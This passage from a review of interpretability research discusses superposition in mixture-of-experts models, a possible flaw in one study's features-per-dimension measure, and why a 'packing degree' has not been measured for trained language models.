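Shi and colleagues add that the study measures only the output matrix and no intermediate layers. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics. Agreement between two exponents can't replace such a test.

### Do mixture-of-experts models pack less?

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many separate subnetworks and the rest stay inactive. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. If a model can skip the computation for inactive neurons, it can replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones without doing more computation.

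*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea on toy autoencoders, not on language models. With 100 features, it compared a single network of 20 dimensions with mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts grew, but the single network reconstructed the inputs more accurately, though the gap was small for the mixtures with the most experts. In mixtures with two or three experts, the sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension became gradual.

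The fall in features per dimension may be partly due to the measure. It adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions in each expert, takes a weighted average of these sums over experts and divides by $k$, the number of experts active at once. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights both as probabilities of use, which sum to $k$, and as average gating weights, which sum to 1. If they are gating weights, the score falls as $k$ rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three mixtures, even if the experts don't change.

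A smaller example avoids this problem because only one expert is active at a time. With six dimensions in total, the single network represented ten features, and a mixture of three experts represented eight. Both held more features than dimensions, but features in different experts could not interfere. Shi and colleagues found no test of the prediction about real mixture-of-experts language models.

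### Why nobody has measured a packing degree

Shi and colleagues found no report of a packing degree for a trained language model measured against a stated list of features, error and decoder. A language model's features have no such list, but in the 800-dimensional toy model of word co-occurrence, the 10,000 words serve as one. The counts of recoverable words given earlier give that model a packing degree of about 0.65 for linear decoders and 5.7 when nonlinear ones are allowed.

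Using the latents of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute makes the measurement circular, because the autoencoder's first half is itself a linear decoder with a ReLU and so recovers its own latents perfectly. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents on a layer of 4,096 dimensions would give a packing degree of 16, even if its weights were random. A meaningful count needs values that come from the input rather than from the activations.

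Shi and colleagues describe a different count by Bereska and colleagues, who calculated how evenly the total activation is spread over the latents and converted this into an effective number of features. This number still depends on how the autoencoder divides the activations. For the earlier circle of twelve points, the solution with twelve latents would give 12, although a cosine and a sine describe the same layer.

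If we treat tokens as the features, we know their values, but the answer is almost trivial. Suppose an embedding layer gives 50,000 tokens different vectors in 4,096 dimensions. An unrestricted decoder can always identify the token from its vector, so the packing degree is about 12. But each position contains exactly one token, so the layer never has to represent two of these features at once.

Rare features are also hard to label and decode. If a property is present at one position in a million, a billion tokens of text would contain only about 1,000 examples, and someone would have to label them without relying on the model. The decoder must also be extremely precise. A decoder that responds wrongly at one position in 100,000 produces ten false alarms for every real case, and its $R^2$ is about −9. The model might still use the feature successfully, since a later layer doesn't have to reconstruct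 its exact value.

It is still possible to establish a lower bound. The packing degree depends on the largest set of features that one decoder can recover, so a partial list is enough. If a single decoder recovered 5,000 independently labelled properties from a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the packing degree would be at least 1.2 at the stated tolerance. A natural first list would record whether each of many common words appears in the preceding passage, because a program can label these properties. A low count would be hard to interpret, however. Attention gives a transformer access to earlier words, so storing them all in one activation vector would have little benefit.
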